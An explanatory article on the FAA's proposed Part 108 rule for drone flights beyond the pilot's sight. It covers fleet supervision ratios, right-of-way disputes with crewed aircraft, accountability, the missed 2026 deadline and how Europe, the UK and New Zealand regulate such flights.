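At a Fourth of July show by Great Lakes Drone Company, several drones lost GPS and switched to an emergency landing. They were supposed to return to the launch site if a signal failed, but they could not navigate there without GPS. The company's chief executive, who was also the pilot, told FLYING in *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* that the drones were still receiving commands. The crew recovered 145 of the 200 drones and left the other 55 to land in a lake for safety reasons.

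Losing 55 drones that way was acceptable because they were flying over water. A delivery drone over a city may have a road, a playground or a power line below it. If 1% of the places where a drone might come straight down are dangerous, one drone landing at a random moment has a 1% chance of a dangerous landing. If a fleet of 76 drones lands all at once, the chance of at least one dangerous landing is 1 − 0.99^76, or 53%.

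A fleet-wide landing therefore makes sense when every drone is in serious danger in the air, for example if a software fault will soon stop their motors. It is a poor response to a single missing drone. Companies can make landings safer by choosing landing places along each route in advance, but a drone can reach them only if it still knows its position. Without GPS, it would need another way to navigate, such as a camera that recognises the ground, or at least a sensor that can distinguish an empty car park from a busy one.

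## The proposed US rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107, the US rules for drones under 55 pounds, normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. Section 107.35 also forbids a person to fly more than one drone at a time, or to serve as remote pilot in command or visual observer for more than one. A company that wants one person to supervise a fleet has to ask the FAA for an exception. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Part 108 would let one person oversee many drones without holding a pilot's certificate.

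### Exceptions, one at a time

Tim Beglau, one of the FAA officials who wrote Part 108, told the m:N Working Group in July 2025 how operators could already get approval to fly beyond the pilot's sight. Operators of small drones can apply for a waiver from Part 107. Larger drones can fly under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter airlines, if the FAA exempts them from provisions that make no sense for an uncrewed aircraft. Delivery companies such as Wing also use Part 135, and seven were operating under it at the time.

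These exceptions have allowed very different numbers of drones per pilot. Wing's pilots each supervise a fleet of delivery drones around Dallas, while one of the two drone-show waivers lets a single pilot fly up to 600 drones on prepared paths and the other allows up to 1,000.

*Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) describes Part 107 as a system of individual waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Each waiver covers only one applicant and one kind of flight. The flight school Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline company that needs 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections running. A waiver is also in one person's name, so that person is responsible and liable even when flying for a company (DRONELIFE, 2025).

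### A coordinator instead of a pilot

According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* ("beyond visual line of sight"), the proposed Part 108 would apply to drones that fly at or below 400 feet and weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load. It would therefore not cover an operator with five cargo aircraft at 24,000 feet.

The company, rather than a pilot, would hold the authorisation. It would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for safety, security and staff training across the whole operation. Flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither job would require a pilot's certificate. According to Pilot Institute, coordinators would need five hours' supervised experience with the particular model of drone, and another five hours every 12 months to stay current.

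The FAA reasons that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). It adds that the industry relies on technology for safety partly because nobody on board can take control.

Some drone companies disagree. DroneUp "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot. It also wants more thorough training and a clearer title than "flight coordinator", which it considers too vague for a safety-critical job. A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 but add a category of low-risk flights with a certificated pilot, who would fly by hand or use simple pre-programmed routes.

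The FAA has a point about flying skill, since Wing's pilots in the Oregon State University study never steered a drone. But they had to judge traffic and weather, and some failed to notice the weather. A certificate would not guarantee better judgement, but five hours of normal flights gives little practice with failures. In the earlier example of 100 drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure per hour, a new coordinator would have a 39% chance of seeing any failure in five hours. An hour in a simulator with a dozen failures would teach more than those five hours.

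The proposal also limits work to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and requires ten hours' rest in every 24. These limits address ordinary fatigue, but not how long a person can watch a screen effectively when little is happening or cope with a heavy workload.

### How many drones per person

Part 108 would set no general ratio of drones to pilots. The FAA would judge each proposal to fly several drones individually. Beglau told the working group that the agency had turned its review of the research into a checklist for judging these proposals. The review covered how people and software handle emergencies, how they share information, and how closely a person has to monitor each aircraft.

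According to Pilot Institute, the manufacturer would also have to state the ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators in each drone's operating instructions. A manufacturer can measure its drone's neglect time in tests, but it does not know what traffic and weather a customer will face, or what other duties the customer's coordinators will have. A ratio that is sensible over farmland could be far too high near a busy heliport.

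The proposal does limit the size of some fleets. Companies could choose between a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly for lower-risk flights, and a certificate, which involves a closer review. Pilot Institute lists these limits for permits:

| Use | Most aircraft | Maximum weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 pounds |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 pounds |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 pounds |
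| Public-interest work, such as disaster response | 25 | 110 pounds |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 pounds |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 pounds |

Pilot Institute puts the limit for farming at ten aircraft, while the law firm Pillsbury puts it at 25. Certificates often have no fleet limit, but the company must run a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

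The fleet limit does not limit how many drones one person may supervise. If the FAA and the manufacturer accepted a ratio of one coordinator to 100 drones, one person could supervise an entire delivery fleet under a permit. The fleet limit would still restrict how many drones a bad software update could disable at once. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticises the FAA for promising "scalable" operations without defining the word or specifying how many drones may fly at the same time.

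### Fewer commands for the human

The FAA expects the drone to fly mostly on its own, an approach it calls simplified user interaction. Pilot Institute explains that the drone would have to stay stable in normal and abnormal conditions, including bad weather and equipment failures, while the coordinator has only limited control over it.

Limiting the commands available to pilots gives them fewer ways to make a situation worse. But in NASA's experiment with automatic avoidance, the lockout that kept pilots from accidentally working against an advisory also delayed them when the automation failed.

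The commands a coordinator needs depend on the failure. When two aircraft are seconds apart, a coordinator with 50 drones has little chance to help, even with a joystick. If a drone has lost GPS but can still hover, the coordinator has time to fly it by hand to a more open space, as one pilot did in the *FleetScape* experiment. Without manual control, the coordinator would have to rely on the drone to find a safe landing place by itself.

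### Separation from other drones

To keep aircraft apart, operators would use automated data service providers, the proposal's term for services like those that already compare flight plans around Dallas. A companion rule, Part 146, would let the FAA approve and regulate these providers.

An operator's obligations would depend on how many people are nearby. Pilot Institute describes five categories, starting with remote areas more than a mile from any group of ten people. In Category 3 and above, which starts within a mile of a group of 25, the operator would have to use an approved method of strategic deconfliction. In Category 4 and above, which starts within half a mile of a group of 100, the operator would also need a certificate. Category 5 starts within half a mile of 2,500 people.

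The categories mainly reflect the danger to people on the ground. Two drones can collide as easily over an empty field as over a suburb, but over the field the wreckage is less likely to hit anyone.

The proposal also defines conformance monitoring as a live check on each drone, which the Dallas service seems to have started without.

### Who gives way to whom

Drones now have to give way to all crewed aircraft. Part 108 would change this, and the change has drawn more opposition than anything else in the proposal. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the public consultation, lists the cases in which a crewed aircraft would keep its priority:

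- it broadcasts its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device
- it is in Class B or Class C airspace, which surrounds busy airports
- it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- it is over a Category 5 area

Everywhere else, the drone would have priority. The duty to detect crewed aircraft would be similarly limited. Drones would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, but they would need to detect those that don't only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas.

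These two provisions work badly together. Suppose a crop duster without ADS-B meets a delivery drone over farmland. The drone is not required to detect the aeroplane and may have no sensor that can. The aeroplane's pilot must give way but, according to ASSURE's research, can seldom see a small drone in time. The coordinator cannot help either if the aeroplane, which is not broadcasting its position, never appears on the display. If a tenth of low-flying aircraft broadcast nothing and the drones cannot detect them, even perfect avoidance of the other 90% would leave about a tenth of the collision risk.

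The FAA considered requiring ADS-B on every crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but did not propose it because of the cost and burden. Instead, the right-of-way rule in effect gives pilots an incentive to fit a device, because those who do keep their priority. The incentive does not protect a pilot who has not yet fitted one or whose device has failed.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed right of way. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and private pilots, wants to keep the present rules and make drones avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast their position. NAAA, the agricultural aviators' association, warns in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Daleo reports that the airline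 pilots' union, ALPA, also fears more risk to crewed aircraft.

DroneUp agrees with the pilots on priority, although the change would favour its own drones. But it proposes requiring all crewed aircraft to carry a device. Other commenters called such a requirement the only workable way to reduce the risk of collision. Opponents argued that drones, as the newcomers, should pay more of the cost of fitting in.

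The FAA was not persuaded that better drone sensors alone would be enough. It noted that supporters of this approach had not answered the practical objections. Other commenters had said that the sensors were prohibitively expensive and that nobody had adequately proved their safety value. Zipline's microphones show that a drone can detect some aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but not that every drone can do so cheaply and reliably.

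In January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation for 14 days to ask about portable devices cheaper than ADS-B. It asked which ones exist, how soon they could be on sale in the United States, and whether they can alert the pilot when they fail. The last question matters for safety because a pilot whose device failed without warning would still expect drones to give way, even though they could no longer detect the aeroplane.

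Part 108 would let drones fly within 50 feet of power lines, bridges and similar structures without further FAA authorisation if the owner agrees. The FAA's reasoning is that crewed aircraft seldom fly there. The helicopter association VAI replies that its members do, for inspections, firefighting and medical flights. VAI's *Part 108* calls the FAA's assumption that crewed aircraft stay more than 400 feet from structures "dangerously incorrect". The FAA may be right about most aircraft, but that is little evidence about the risk near a power line that a helicopter crew inspects every month.

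### Who answers for a failure

Under Part 108, the operations supervisor is "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safe operation of all the company's drones. US law has long used nearly the same words for the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft. But that pilot sits at the controls of one aircraft, while the supervisor does not control any drone directly and may be busy with other work when something goes wrong.

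Andrew Lacher of NASA gave the m:N Working Group a useful distinction between authority, responsibility and accountability. Authority is the power to make decisions, responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and accountability is the obligation to answer for what happened. Legal liability is a separate question. Lacher argued that people can delegate authority and responsibility to software, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable.

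Suppose a drone flying under Part 108 hits a crane that appeared after the morning inspection, as happened in Tolleson. The company operating the drone must identify and reduce hazards along its routes, so the FAA would probably investigate the company and its supervisor first. A coordinator who ignored an alert would have to explain why. If the drone's sensors performed worse than the manufacturer had declared, the manufacturer would bear some of the blame. The company would have to report the loss of control to the FAA, and its records would name the staff assigned to the flight.

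This division is fairer than making a waiver holder responsible for everything, but it could still put the blame on the wrong person. The regulators at the working group's meeting discussed the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A coordinator with 100 drones and a few buttons fits that description, as does a supervisor who relies on a manufacturer's ratio and cannot check it. The regulators concluded that the company and the person who put the aircraft in the air would remain accountable, however much software they use.

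A pilot in command can also break a rule when safety requires it. A coordinator may have the same right but lack the command needed to use it. The proposal would be clearer if responsibility in an emergency depended on what each person could see and do at the time.

### A missed deadline

Congress required the FAA to issue the final rule within 16 months of publishing the proposal, by 7 December 2026. The FAA missed that deadline, as Ryan reported the next morning. The rule had been under review at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs since 10 July. The FAA had published the proposal nearly 11 months late, and the White House had originally wanted a final rule by February 2026.

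AUVSI, the drone industry's association, urged the government to publish Parts 108 and 146 at once because companies had planned around the deadline. The association is particularly concerned about how operators with waivers will move to the new system. AOPA had instead asked for a revised proposal and another round of comments before any final rule.

Companies still need waivers and exemptions until the final rule takes effect. Beglau said that under Part 108, delivery companies would no longer have to renew their exemptions, and their staff could move into supervisory roles. Under the proposal, holders of a Part 107 certificate could no longer apply for waivers to fly beyond sight. Part 107 would still govern flights within sight, so a pilot who wants to fly two drones at once over a field would presumably still need a waiver from section 107.35. The final text may differ on any of these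 points. Industry officials in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the rule a starting point for flying on a commercial scale.

### How other countries decide

The European Union has no single ratio of drones to pilots for these flights. An operator prepares a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which rates the danger to people on the ground and in the air and requires safeguards to match, and must convince the regulator before flying. The limits that Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol described to the working group, usually four drones per pilot and sometimes ten, come from these assessments. Because the drones are not fully autonomous, a pilot or operator must still be in command.

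The same method was also used to approve a light show in which two pilots flew 600 drones with four observers and a project manager. That is 300 drones per pilot, 75 times the usual ratio. Hately added that some operations became more confused when a second operator joined without a clear division of roles, so adding people to improve the ratio does not always improve safety.

The United Kingdom adopted its own version of SORA in April 2025. It also leaves the operator to make the case instead of setting one number for everybody. SORA includes a human factors evaluation of the controls and displays, where regulators can ask for evidence about workload, but it does not prescribe an experiment like NASA's.

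New Zealand has taken smaller steps. Scott Griffith of its Civil Aviation Authority said that one person supervises at most three drones when spraying crops. These flights stay close to the ground and use automatic checks before take-off and alerts in flight. The authority has also proposed trials with two uncrewed aircraft under instrument flight rules. The aircraft would first fly the same route at different heights, then overtake each other, then fly in opposite directions. The trials would get gradually harder before anyone tried more aircraft per pilot.

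### A fixed ratio or a safety case

A fixed ratio has the advantage that an inspector can check it by counting, but the right number varies too much between jobs. A limit of four aircraft per pilot would have allowed the simulated wildfire mission and forbidden the much easier delivery mission.

The alternative is a safety case, in which the operator states exactly what it will do, what could go wrong and why the remaining risk is acceptable. This performance-based approach can account for the airspace, the automation and the staff. But it depends on evidence that usually comes from the operator, which has a commercial reason to want a high ratio of aircraft to pilots.

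The m:N Working Group is developing tools for this kind of evidence. One of its subgroups replaced the ratio m:N with m:E:N, where E stands for exceptions, or events that need a person. The subgroup has classified exceptions by seven characteristics and plans to simulate many random shifts to see how they accumulate.

An invented example shows why E matters even when the ratio of pilots to drones stays at 1:20. A pilot has 20 drones, and each produces an exception every ten hours, so the pilot gets two an hour. If each exception takes one minute, the pilot is busy 3% of the time, and there is a 3% chance that another begins before the first is over. If each takes 15 minutes, the pilot is busy half the time, and the chance of an overlap rises to 39%.

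A second subgroup has looked for measures beyond workload and situation awareness, with decision diagrams to help evaluators choose among them. In July 2025 the group set up a subgroup on validation, co-led by Wendy Ljungren of Anzen Unmanned. The discussions that led to it covered many of the right problems, including failures that affect the whole fleet, unusual combinations of events, and how far a regulator can rely on simulations. The group publishes advice, and bodies such as ASTM and RTCA write the standards.

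ASTM was already preparing a guide to autonomy in aviation. The guide would help an operator describe a system precisely by specifying who does each task, who can give commands and who has the final say, rather than by assigning a fixed level of autonomy like those for self-driving cars. But it makes only recommendations and sets no minimum standard that a system must meet.

A pass mark for handling emergencies would require a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that coordinators mishandle fewer than one emergency in 20, a company would need 59 simulated emergencies in a row without a mistake. For fewer than one in 100, it would need 299. That many tests would be practical in a simulator, but the results would be meaningful only if the coordinators didn't know what was coming and the failures resembled real ones.

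Regulators can combine the two approaches by approving a low ratio of drones to pilots first and raising it as the evidence grows. Transport Canada describes a similar progression from research to special approvals, then standard operations, and finally general rules. The approved ratio should apply to stated conditions, such as one type of drone in light traffic with automatic avoidance working. If the avoidance system fails or a storm arrives, the company would have to fly fewer drones or bring in more staff. It should have to show beforehand that it can do so in time.
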